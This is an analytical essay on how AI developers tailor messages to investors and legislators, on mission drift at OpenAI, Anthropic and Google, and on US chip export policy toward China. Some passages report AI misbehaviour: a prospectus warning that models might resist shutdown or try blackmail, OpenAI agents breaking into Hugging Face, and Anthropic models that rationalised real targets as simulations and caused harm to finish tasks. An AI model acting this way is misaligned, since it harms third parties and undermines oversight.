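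The August 2026 statement was more specific. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta would open the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks", and Meta did so 66 days later. TechTarget's *Zuckerberg's manifesto* had doubted that Meta would deliver on its vision, but Meta kept this promise. The letter's broader promise was to release "some open source models soon", which Meta could keep by releasing only Muse Glimmer.

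Musk came closest to a general rule when he said in February 2025 that xAI would open its previous model once Grok 3 was stable, probably within a few months. xAI published Grok 2.5 six months later. A firmer version would oblige a developer to publish each model within, say, six months of launching its successor, unless an outside evaluator found a danger that existing open models didn't already pose. A developer that replaces its models quickly would lose little by keeping that promise, because its customers would already have moved to newer models. A company that sells its best model would lose far more by publishing it, and none of the American developers that now sell leading models has promised to do so.

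## Different messages for different audiences

Audience-dependent messaging means giving different listeners different answers to the same question. Comparing answers that one speaker gave at about the same time largely rules out the possibility that events changed the message. Events may explain why Zuckerberg's message changed across his letters on open models, which he wrote over two years in which Meta's rank rose and fell.

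Messages to different audiences can differ in emphasis, omit facts or contradict each other. If a company talks to investors about revenue and to legislators about safety, its messages differ only in emphasis as long as both are true and neither hides something the listener needs. Leaving out a fact that would probably change the listener's decision is an omission, and making statements that can't both be true is a contradiction. A difference in emphasis is weak evidence because nearly everyone adjusts emphasis to their audience. A contradiction shows that at least one statement is wrong, but not which. An observer should also check who was speaking, because a company's lawyers, lobbyists and chief executive may honestly disagree.

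### How a second listener changes the message

The economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons modelled this situation in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989). A speaker knows something that two listeners don't, and can tell them about it. Talking doesn't directly affect the speaker, but what each listener then does will. The paper compares what the listeners learn in private conversations with what they learn from one public message.

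Suppose an AI company knows whether its next model is powerful or ordinary. Investors who think it is powerful will pay more for the company's shares, and legislators who think so will pass stricter rules. The figures are invented and in millions of dollars.

| The company's model | Gain if investors believe it is powerful | Cost if legislators believe it is powerful | Net gain from claiming so in public |
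|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful | 50 | 30 | +20 |
| Ordinary | 20 | 30 | −10 |

The company gains less from claiming a powerful model when its model is ordinary, because investors will discover the truth at launch. In private meetings, it would always tell investors that its model was powerful and always tell legislators that it was ordinary, so neither audience would learn anything. In public, a company with a powerful model gains 20 by saying so, while one with an ordinary model would lose 10 by making the same claim and so tells the truth. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, because the presence of each audience makes the speaker honest with the other.

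A second listener can also stop a speaker from being honest with the first. Suppose a company finds a fault in a model that a hospital uses. Warning the hospital is worth 10 to the company, because the hospital will then trust it and remain a customer, so the company gives the warning in private. If a regulator were listening and would order a repair costing 40, the company would keep quiet and the hospital would never hear about the fault. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. If the hospital's business were worth 50, the company would give the warning even with the regulator listening, and both would learn about the fault.

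A confidential pitch to investors may exaggerate more than a speech that legislators also hear, so an observer can't assume that private statements are more honest than public ones. Contradictions are most likely between private statements to different audiences, such as a lobbying paper and an investor briefing, because a company that expects both audiences to read a document has to write something that suits both.

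### Altman on licensing

On 16 May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the development of AI above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. Eight days later, in London, he told reporters that OpenAI would try to comply with the European Union's AI Act but would stop operating there if it couldn't. He was concerned that the draft might class OpenAI's models as "high risk", which would have brought stricter requirements. Two days later, he said that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

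In June 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* that OpenAI had argued to EU officials in September 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways. His report drew on documents that the European Commission had released under freedom of information rules. OpenAI told *TIME* that European policymakers had asked for its comments, and that both the draft AI Act and the technology had since changed.

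The London remarks are a better comparison with the testimony than the 2022 paper, because OpenAI wrote the paper before ChatGPT existed. The remarks don't contradict what Altman told the senators, since someone can want licences for more dangerous future models and still think that today's general-purpose models don't deserve a high-risk label. But he was recommending a rule to one legislature while his company resisted another's. A senator who knew this could have asked which licence conditions OpenAI would accept. The European position is better evidence of what OpenAI wanted than the testimony, because the AI Act was close to becoming law, while the American agency was only an idea.

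In May 2025, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. This comes close to contradicting his 2023 position, because a licence that a company needs before it can develop a model is a form of prior approval. Altman told the committee that he had become more afraid of regulation going too far as he learned more about how the world works. In those two years, DeepSeek had also shown that Chinese developers were close behind, and a president who wanted light regulation had taken office. Altman's audience had changed too, from a panel chaired by a Democrat who wanted AI rules to one chaired by Ted Cruz, a Republican who didn't.

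Altman may therefore have changed his mind, adjusted to what Congress would pass, or told each chairman what he wanted to hear. The last explanation is slightly less likely because in September 2026 he backed Amodei's call for slower development while Trump was still dismissing fears about AI. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, so he seems to have been responding more to events than to the party in power. However, he was endorsing outside evaluators and coordination, not licensing.

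### Why companies warn investors about so much

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States face much stricter rules about what they tell investors than about what they tell anyone else. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue a company if its registration document contains a false statement about something important, even without proof that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the executives who sign the document can be liable too.

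The same law encourages companies to list every danger they can think of. Buyers can also sue over an important omission, but they will struggle to sue over a danger the company warned them about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adding a warning costs $1 million in lawyers' time and lost investor enthusiasm, while omitting it would cost $5 billion in damages if the danger materialised. The company would then save money on average by including any danger with a chance above 1 in 5,000. A company that expects an AI catastrophe would therefore print the same warning as one that thinks it barely possible. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks before they go public.

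A company's admissions about its past are more informative, because a company can't describe something as a mere possibility once it has happened. In 2021 an appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for allegedly doing this with a privacy flaw. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic cited its recent cybersecurity incidents when it told investors that autonomous AI could have unintended results.

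The law also limits what a company can say outside the prospectus. Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential filing on 1 June in a short notice that followed a securities rule and gave no price or number of shares. When the Los Angeles Times columnist asked about the prospectus in October, Anthropic declined to comment and cited these rules, so its silence doesn't suggest that it was hiding anything.

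### Anthropic's prospectus and Amodei's warnings

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026, and 93 of its 335 pages were about risks. It told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that its models might "resist shutdown" or try blackmail to stay in operation, and that it might not have time to evaluate new models properly if AI sped up their development. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover the harm from a catastrophe.

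Legal caution doesn't account for all of this. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* puts the figure for SpaceX, which owns xAI and sold shares under the same law in June, at 38 pages of more than 250. Part of the difference may come from SpaceX's rocket business or from the habits of each company's lawyers. Fear of lawsuits also doesn't explain warnings about human extinction well, since nobody would survive to sue.

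Amodei's public warnings gave Anthropic another reason to mention catastrophe in its prospectus. His September essay had warned that AI agents might soon be able to take over much of the internet, and on 23 September he and Altman briefed the UN Security Council on AI. If Anthropic had then left catastrophe out of the prospectus, buyers could have asked why its chief executive was warning the public about it but not them. In Farrell and Gibbons's terms, the public audience disciplined what Anthropic told investors.

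The tone still differs. Amodei's essay gave a date and a reason to slow down, while Anthropic told investors that many of the same dangers "could adversely affect our business". Mowshowitz complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic plays down the danger to sound like a normal company. This is a difference of emphasis. An investor would probably want to know that the chief executive thought such a takeover possible within a year, but he had published that view six weeks earlier, and the press repeated it when the prospectus came out.

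Anthropic's messages to its two audiences come closer to conflicting on AI that builds better AI. In his September essay, Amodei gave it as his first reason for slowing the industry. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it develops such AI. Both can be true, since a company may need to do something to survive while wishing that everyone would do it more slowly. But a legislator might take the essay as a promise of restraint, while an investor might take the prospectus as a promise of speed. Anthropic can satisfy both only if there is no general slowdown, or if a slowdown leaves it in the lead.

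The Los Angeles Times counted 42 uses of "Company Purpose", Anthropic's term for its public benefit goal, in the document. Anthropic also says it "cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". This protects it against a shareholder who claims that Anthropic promised to help humanity and failed. The disclaimer is weaker evidence about the commitment of the founders, who will keep voting control after the sale, because lawyers would add it even for a fully committed company.

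A clearer omission is spending on safety. The draft prospectus that Reuters saw gave no figure for it, the Hindustan Times reports, although Anthropic had published its 6% estimate in September. Investors could have looked up that estimate, but Anthropic left it out of a document where an error could have led to lawsuits rather than just embarrassment. A careful company might do that with a rough estimate from a single week, so the omission is a reason to trust the figure a little less, but not to think that Anthropic concealed it.

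A single public statement can also mean different things to different audiences. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic filed its confidential draft for a share sale on 1 June and three days later published its report on self-improving AI, with its call for a way to slow or pause development. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, which a legislator could read as a warning and an investor as proof of a technical lead. Altman had already called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". The timing alone is weak evidence that the report was aimed at investors, since a company that spends most of a year preparing a share sale will publish almost everything close to some step in the process. Anthropic also limited the idea to a pause that leading developers in several countries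 would join and could verify, so investors had little reason to fear it would soon cut sales.

Anthropic sent the draft to the regulator in confidence, and Reuters reported its contents weeks before the public version came out. The warnings about existential risk, resisting shutdown and blackmail appear in both versions, so Anthropic kept its most alarming claims in the version it expected the public to read.

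OpenAI has addressed investors in similar language. Before its 2025 restructuring, it warned investors in its profit-making arm that they might never see a return and that its duty to its mission came before profit. It said it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". OpenAI published the notice on its website, so the public and investors read the same words. The notice might have put off some buyers, which makes it more credible than a statement that risked nothing, but investors kept paying higher prices, so few of them can have taken it literally. According to CFO Dive, OpenAI announced a confidential filing in June 2026. A public version would show whether the company still tells investors that its mission comes first, now that they would have a legal claim if it misled them.

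### What Anthropic told Congress

On 10 August 2026, 22 members of the House wrote to ask Anthropic about the three break-ins it had disclosed in July, as described in Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*. Anthropic replied on 24 August. Casar (2026), who had led the request, answered that the company had not fully answered most of the questions and had not released the logs. Anthropic did not say, among other things, how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside the limits set for it. Omissions are easier to establish in an exchange like this one because the audience has put its questions in writing.

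The reply was candid elsewhere. Casar quotes an admission that one model, Mythos 5, recognized that uploading a malicious software package would do real damage unless the test was a simulation, and then convinced itself that it was one.

On 9 September Anthropic published a fuller assessment. It withdrew its July account, which had called the incidents closer to operational failures, meaning that people had set up the tests badly. It now described two kinds of misalignment: a habit of explaining away evidence that the targets were real, and a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which it had found after coming across more transcripts in August. Its 24 August reply to Congress had dated the earliest incident to April. That reply was misleading if its writers already knew about the January case, and otherwise only out of date. Anthropic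 hadn't confirmed to Casar that there were only three incidents, so it had at least avoided giving a false assurance.

Anthropic told Congress that the break-ins came from misconfigured tests "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", a phrase it later retracted. The phrase can be defended as literally true, because Anthropic's September assessment found that the models had behaved badly but had pursued no goal beyond the task they had been given. A legislator would still have taken it to mean that only the test set-up was at fault, so even on the kindest reading, leaving out the models' bad behaviour was a serious omission. The people who wrote the phrase may have already known the company's conclusions, in which case they gave Congress a milder account than their colleagues had reached. Otherwise, they were repeating what Anthropic had said publicly in July.

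By late October, Anthropic was warning investors that the consequences of "misaligned behavior" could grow more severe as its models gained autonomy. It had finished its assessment by then, which may fully explain the franker wording. But investors could also sue over a misleading statement without proving intent, while members of Congress writing to a company on their own authority have little power to punish an incomplete answer.

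## How missions drift

Mission drift occurs when an organisation's working goals gradually move away from its founding purpose. Detecting it requires comparing what a company said and did years apart, because differences between statements from the same month can show only that the company tailors its message to its audience.

Drift differs from deception, in which leaders never held the goal they announced, or gave it up while still claiming it. It also differs from a change of strategy, in which leaders keep the goal and choose new means for reasons they can give. Suppose a charity that runs a food bank opens a café to fund it. If the café's profits buy food, the charity has changed its strategy. If the founders always wanted a café business and used the food bank to attract donors, they deceived people. The charity has drifted if, ten years later, its managers close the food bank because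 it loses money, and none of them can say when they began to care more about the café.

### How an organisation with two aims loses one

*The governance of social enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) examines organisations that pursue a social mission by selling goods or services. Their boards are accountable for both social and commercial performance, and to several groups that want different things. Some of these organisations keep their commercial and social work separate, as the charity with the café does. Others, which Wolf and Mair (2019) call integrated hybrids, pursue both aims through a single activity.

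Frontier developers are mostly integrated, because they say the product they sell is what will benefit humanity. This makes drift easy to miss, because a developer that starts choosing products for their revenue goes on doing the same kind of work, whereas anyone can see a food bank close.

A developer's mission can also lose priority to revenue without anyone deciding that it should, because the developer knows much more about its revenue than about its progress on the mission. Revenue is measured daily in dollars, while nobody has a unit for benefit to humanity or catastrophes avoided. A manager will find out within weeks if sales fall by a tenth, but may never know if safety research becomes a tenth less useful.

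Investors also put pressure on companies from outside. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described a mechanism they called amoral drift. Suppose a bidder who plans to raise profits by polluting offers $110 for each $100 share in a company. A shareholder with 100 shares would gain $1,000 by selling, but she would give up $50,000 to prevent the pollution. If the decision were hers alone, she would refuse. If her shares have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the outcome, she weighs an expected loss of $50 against a gain of $1,000 and sells. Managers who foresee this adopt the polluting strategy themselves to keep bidders away.

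Until 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had no public shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, finds a different source of drift in such companies, "superstakeholders", meaning staff and suppliers who hold shares. Start-ups have little cash, so they pay scarce researchers and providers of computing power partly in equity. Like ordinary investors, these shareholders then want the company to take profitable risks, but they can also cripple it by leaving.

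An organisation's goals can also change as its staff change, even if no individual's goals do. *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises* (Cornforth, 2014) lists careful staff selection as a defence against drift, but this gets harder as a company grows. Anthropic had seven founders and, by September 2026, about 5,300 employees. People who join a company once it is rich may want different things from those who joined when it was risky.

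### OpenAI takes on investors

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a non-profit, in part so that nobody could oblige them to maximise profit. In its tax filing for 2016, OpenAI explained the choice as a way to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the non-profit's control, saying that donations could not pay for the computing power it needed. Microsoft invested $1 billion, and OpenAI capped its return at 100 times the investment. OpenAI's 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the cap as a safeguard, so that "we aren't incentivized to attempt to capture value without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophic. The same passage named a second safeguard, the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer rival that came close to AGI first and to help it instead. At this point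 OpenAI could reasonably call the new structure a change of strategy, because it had a reason for taking investors' money and had named safeguards against letting profit override its mission.

The board crisis of November 2023 tested whether OpenAI's non-profit could use its control over the company. The directors dismissed Altman, partly over a minor quarrel about Toner's CSET study, but he was back within five days. Financial pressure helps explain why the decision didn't last. Investors were backing out of a planned purchase of employees' shares and considering valuing their own at zero. The sale went ahead after Altman returned, valuing OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. An employee whose shares had been worth $1 million could now sell them for nearly $2.8 million. Microsoft, which had no seat on the board, offered jobs to all employees who wanted to leave. Altman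 had once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss a chief executive but not the means to run the company afterwards. This is consistent with the superstakeholder explanation, though the Harvard chapter describes its account of what happened as speculative. Staff may also have trusted Altman, or been angry that the directors explained so little. If people with few or no shares threatened to leave as readily as those with many, money was probably not the main reason. OpenAI's new board attributed the affair to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old directors, most of whom left.

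### The conversion of 2025

Late in 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it became a more conventional business, which gave it a financial reason to change. Scholars have proposed the opposite arrangement as a remedy for drift. Investors would hold cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, so existing owners would lose money by drifting.

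OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the non-profit's control. OpenAI dropped that provision in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and completed the conversion on 28 October. The business became a public benefit corporation controlled by the original non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about 26% of it. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft got 27%, worth about $135 billion. The conversion also removed the cap on profits. Two months later, the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment.

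Suppose the old caps would have limited investors and staff to $1 trillion in total (an invented figure), with everything above that going to the non-profit.

| Total that OpenAI eventually pays out | Non-profit's share under the old caps | Foundation's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

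The Foundation is better off if OpenAI becomes merely a very successful company, and worse off if AI transforms the economy, which is the future the Foundation's mission is about. It will get more shares if OpenAI's valuation reaches a set milestone, which would narrow the difference but probably not eliminate it.

OpenAI's chairman, Taylor (2025), accepted roughly this trade in public when he wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the non-profit "now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Someone who thinks money will do the most good before AGI could sincerely prefer the new terms. OpenAI's *Our structure* adds that the non-profit has always controlled the business and still does, and that the two have the same mission. OpenAI had also promised that the new company's charter would require the mission to guide every safety decision.

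The value of that control depends on who exercises it. The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a release. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Attorney General Rob Bonta said he had won concessions to keep charitable assets for their intended purpose and to put safety first. But *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review by campaigners a year later, found that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors did not also sit on the company's board. One of the two, the safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline in OpenAI's agreement with California. The nine directors on both boards help decide both what the mission requires and what the business needs, and an outsider can't tell which role a decision reflects.

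Some evidence points away from drift. OpenAI filed confidentially for a share sale in June 2026 but, according to *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026), ruled out a listing that year because of concerns about AI safety. A company that had come to care only about money would normally sell shares to the public. However, OpenAI could still raise a great deal privately. It also had a good reason to avoid a prospectus, because ten state attorneys general had asked the securities regulator to look into Altman's stakes in companies that did business with OpenAI.

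### The Charter's promise and the tax forms

The second safeguard, the promise to assist a safer rival, is now in doubt. Altman's principles of April 2026 don't include it, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped it. Yet in mid-2026 OpenAI's website still had the 2018 Charter with the promise intact. The closest passage in Altman's text is an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to "collaborate with" other AGI projects before going further, which doesn't require it to stop competing. He also promises to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he doesn't mention the Charter. By then OpenAI had a rival, Anthropic, that described itself as safety-conscious and sometimes had the better model, so OpenAI might soon have had to give something up to keep the promise.

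OpenAI's mission statement has a longer record, because American charities must describe their mission in a yearly tax filing, which the tax authority can use to judge whether they qualify for their tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares these filings.

| Filing for | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| 2016 | First version: benefit "humanity as a whole", without needing a financial return; help the world build safe AI; share plans openly |
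| 2018 | Dropped working with a larger community and sharing plans openly |
| 2020 | Dropped "as a whole" |
| 2021 | Would "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" itself, instead of helping the world to build it |
| 2022 | Added "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Cut everything except ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

Critics have focused on the loss of "safely" in the last version. Ebrahim, one of the three scholars behind the 2014 study, sees the changes as a signal that OpenAI now puts profit above the safety of its products. Dagens' *OpenAI drops ‘safely’ from mission statement after for-profit restructuring* reports OpenAI's reply that the phrasing had evolved but the goal had stayed the same. This reply has some merit, because the 2024 wording is almost exactly the mission in the 2018 Charter, which never contained the word "safely". But the Charter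 covered safety in a separate section, and the tax form no longer covers it.

The phrase about financial return is more revealing because OpenAI kept it for five years after starting to promise investors a return. OpenAI removed it only in a form released in November 2025, a month after the conversion. An observer who waited for the mission statement to change would have noticed the drift, if it was drift, years late.

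### What Musk's lawsuit decided

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity", and asked the court to remove Altman and undo the conversion. On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland found against him after less than two hours of deliberation, and the judge adopted its verdict. The jurors decided only that he had sued too late and did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates for his three claims as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022. Musk said he would appeal.

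OpenAI's lawyers argued that Elon Musk's gifts had come without conditions and that the company had needed the new structure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). They also pointed out that Musk had himself wanted a for-profit OpenAI under his control. In early 2018 he proposed taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or folding OpenAI into Tesla. Musk saw the need for capital even though he later sued over the change, which is good evidence that the need was real, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had to remove the cap on investor returns in 2025.

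Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* describes time limits for suing of two or three years, which suit a single broken promise better than a gradual change. In 2019 a worried donor could have looked at the profit cap and the non-profit's control and decided to wait. By the time OpenAI removed the cap, it may have been too late to sue over the first step. A state attorney general can normally sue to enforce the duties of a charity's directors, and doesn't have to wait for a donor to act. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, negotiated concessions from OpenAI before it completed the conversion.

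### Google's list of things it would not build

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles that listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 Google removed the list. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, justified the new principles by citing global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. Google instead promised to maintain human oversight, respect international law, and proceed where it judges that the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks.

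Google gave its reason openly, so it didn't deceive anyone about the change. The reason may also be sincere, since Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed how people in many democracies think about defence. But outsiders can catch the company breaking a list of forbidden uses, whereas they can almost never catch it breaking a promise to weigh benefits against risks. Competition in research didn't require the change, because a company that declines to build weapons can train its models just as fast, though it loses government contracts.

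Google's case fits poorly with two popular theories of how to prevent drift. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes in its parent company through special shares, a defence that Hart and Zingales recommend, but Google still dropped the pledge. The staff who forced Google to adopt the pledge were also partly paid in shares, as OpenAI's were. Giving up Maven cost each of them almost nothing, whereas losing Altman might have wiped out OpenAI employees' savings. Paying staff in shares may do little harm to a mission until the mission threatens to cost them a lot of money.

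The old motto of Google's founders was "Don't be evil", but in 2011, seven years after the company went public, the Federal Trade Commission accused it of deceiving users about their privacy, according to the Los Angeles Times column on Anthropic's prospectus. Google settled without admitting wrongdoing.

### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic has tried to protect its mission in two ways. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, made up of outsiders with no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of its directors. The seven founders jointly vote a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters however many shares the company issues. The arrangement ends about three years after fewer than three founders remain at the company.

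In the takeover example, the shareholder sold because her own decision hardly mattered. The decision of Anthropic's founders does matter, since nobody can take over the company without them. Their share therefore blocks the form of drift that Hart and Zingales described, but it doesn't prevent drift if the founders themselves change. Financial pressure could change them, since they own a great deal of stock and have to pay for the computing power they have ordered.

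| Structure | What it can prevent | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders suing successfully just because directors gave up some profit | Directors putting profit first |
| OpenAI Foundation | Investors replacing the company's directors | Staff leaving together; directors who sit on both boards favouring the business |
| OpenAI's agreement with California | Breaches of its terms | Choices that meet the terms and still put revenue first |
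| Anthropic's Trust | Investors choosing most of the directors | The founders and staff overruling it together |
| Anthropic's founders' share | A takeover or an investors' revolt | A change in the founders' own goals |

According to Mowshowitz, the founders can overrule the Trust with the support of employees, who vote on special matters through Class E shares. Employees get these votes almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. This is a clever answer to the superstakeholder problem, because someone who has promised their shares away gains less from a higher price, though they may still want the price to rise for the charity's sake. Google and Amazon hold only non-voting stock, but Anthropic owes Google $114.5 billion and Amazon $110 billion for computing, and a supplier of that size hardly needs a vote to have influence, as Microsoft showed at OpenAI in 2023.

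Outsiders would also struggle to make the Trust do its job. Anthropic's legal advisers have said that large, long-standing stockholders can sue to enforce the Trust. According to the Harvard chapter, these stockholders might sue trustees who cost the company money, but presumably not trustees who allowed something unsafe but profitable.

Other critics think these structures protect the mission too well. In a paper whose abstract LexBlog reproduces, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard object to self-appointed "mission guardians" who decide how much of the investors' profit to sacrifice. They found only one earlier example, at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where they say the guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. Guardians whom nobody can remove can also drift from the mission, and they may define it as whatever they want to do.

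### Signs of drift

A change is less likely to be drift if leaders foresaw it before they had a commercial reason for it. Sutskever's 2016 email to Musk about becoming less open makes OpenAI's later secrecy look more like a plan than like drift. No known document from those years anticipates removing the profit cap, so drift remains a better explanation for that change.

The direction of the changes also matters, because leaders who adapt honestly to new facts should sometimes tighten the constraints on themselves. OpenAI added "safely" in 2022 and appointed Christiano in 2026, but it dropped the word after two years, and California required an appointment of that kind. The changes that gave OpenAI more freedom to earn money were larger, and most of them have lasted. The rising cost of computing power could explain all of those changes without any loss of concern for the mission, so the pattern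 is only moderate evidence of such a loss.

If a company adopted a new means for the sake of its mission, it should replace any safeguard that the new means removes. OpenAI could have raised the profit cap substantially, which would have kept the principle and still attracted investors. It could have amended the Charter's promise to state clearly what would trigger it and who would decide. Google could have shortened its list instead of deleting it. When a company replaces a safeguard with a vaguer one, observers should ask what the old one would have forbidden in the year after the change.

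The best evidence comes when the new means and the old goal conflict, and a company's choice shows which it will give up. For OpenAI, that would be its Foundation blocking a release the company's managers wanted and investors were counting on. For Anthropic, it would be the Trust's directors refusing something the founders wanted, and the founders accepting the refusal even though they and the staff had the votes to overrule the Trust.

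## What governments' choices show

Mission drift is hard to trace in a company partly because the same people can stay in charge while their goals change. Democratic governments pose a different problem because voters replace the people in charge while the country and its ministries keep their names. In January 2025, Joe Biden's administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. Donald Trump's administration dropped it that May, before most of its terms took effect. The reversal shows that the two administrations wanted different things, rather than that one government was inconsistent. The long gap before a replacement, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts at eighteen months, is better evidence about Trump's administration because nobody else was in power.

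Several agencies also share most decisions. The replacement rule, issued in November 2026, restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries' data centres. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues such rules, but BIS (2026) described this one as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets that wording as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that month about Commerce's delays in restricting some of Nvidia's exports, according to an Associated Press report relayed in Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule is therefore good evidence of what the Treasury wanted, but much weaker evidence that Commerce had changed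 its mind.

### American chip sales to China

The Trump administration's declared aim is technological dominance, and since 2022 American administrations have tried to protect the country's lead by limiting the chips China can buy. Trump's has both tightened and loosened these limits, in decisions about two Nvidia chips: the H20, a weak chip designed to comply with earlier limits, and the much more powerful H200.

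| Date | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, which stops sales | |
| July–August 2025 | Allows H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue | Questions Nvidia about the H20's security and discourages companies from buying it |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Allows H200 sales to approved buyers and takes 25% | |
| August 2026 | | Licenses the first H200 deliveries, case by case |
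| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries | Still withholds approval for large H200 imports |

Before January 2026, Commerce normally refused requests to sell chips like the H200 to China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) sets out the new terms. Nvidia could ship China at most half the quantity it shipped to American customers, and the sales could not reduce US supply. Buyers had to pass compliance checks, a third party in the United States had to test the chips, and the government collected its 25% as a tariff when the chips entered the country.

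The US government could have kept refusing to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that selling it under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until he resigned in November 2026, had similarly argued in his lobbying that keeping American chips out of China would help Chinese chipmakers.

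The argument is coherent, but it holds only if each imported chip displaces more than its own computing power in Chinese-made chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States has 100 units of computing power and China has 20. Selling China chips worth 10 units immediately raises its total to 30 and cuts the American lead from 5 times to 3.3 times. If China would otherwise have 60 units of home-made computing power in three years, the sale improves the later American lead only if losing customers to American chips keeps Chinese chipmakers below 50.

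Beijing made that unlikely. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a July 2026 report that Chinese officials had told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, but wanted them to put Chinese chips first for inference (running a finished model). Chinese chipmakers would thus keep most of their customers whatever sales Washington allowed. If the American government cared only about the size of its lead, it should have reconsidered the licences then. It kept them, although it may have expected Beijing to relent.

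Other motives fit the record at least as well. In 2025 Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to a trade truce. The Business Times' *Trump hails 'great' ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal* describes an understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology curbs and China would keep supplying critical minerals. America needs those minerals for its weapons and electronics, so a president who put security first might still have sold the chips. The truce would also explain why tougher limits came only after American officials had complained repeatedly that too few rare earths were arriving.

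The government's share of the sales is a weaker explanation. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. Even if the 25% applied to all of those sales, the government received $600 million, roughly 0.05% of its quarterly revenue. It did go to some trouble for the money. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the chips are made in Taiwan, so officials could charge a tariff only by routing them through America. However, the testing requirement is a separate reason for that route.

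How strictly officials applied the security conditions is better evidence of how much they valued security than the conditions themselves. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* describes a New York Times investigation of New Matrix, a company that the Commerce Department had cleared to buy H200s. Reporters found an empty building at the company's listed address, and its owners had links to an investment firm that Washington had restricted in 2024. Visiting an address takes very little effort compared with the risk that the check is meant to exclude. The New York Times also found dozens of other doubtful approvals, which makes it less likely that this one was an isolated mistake by an overstretched office.

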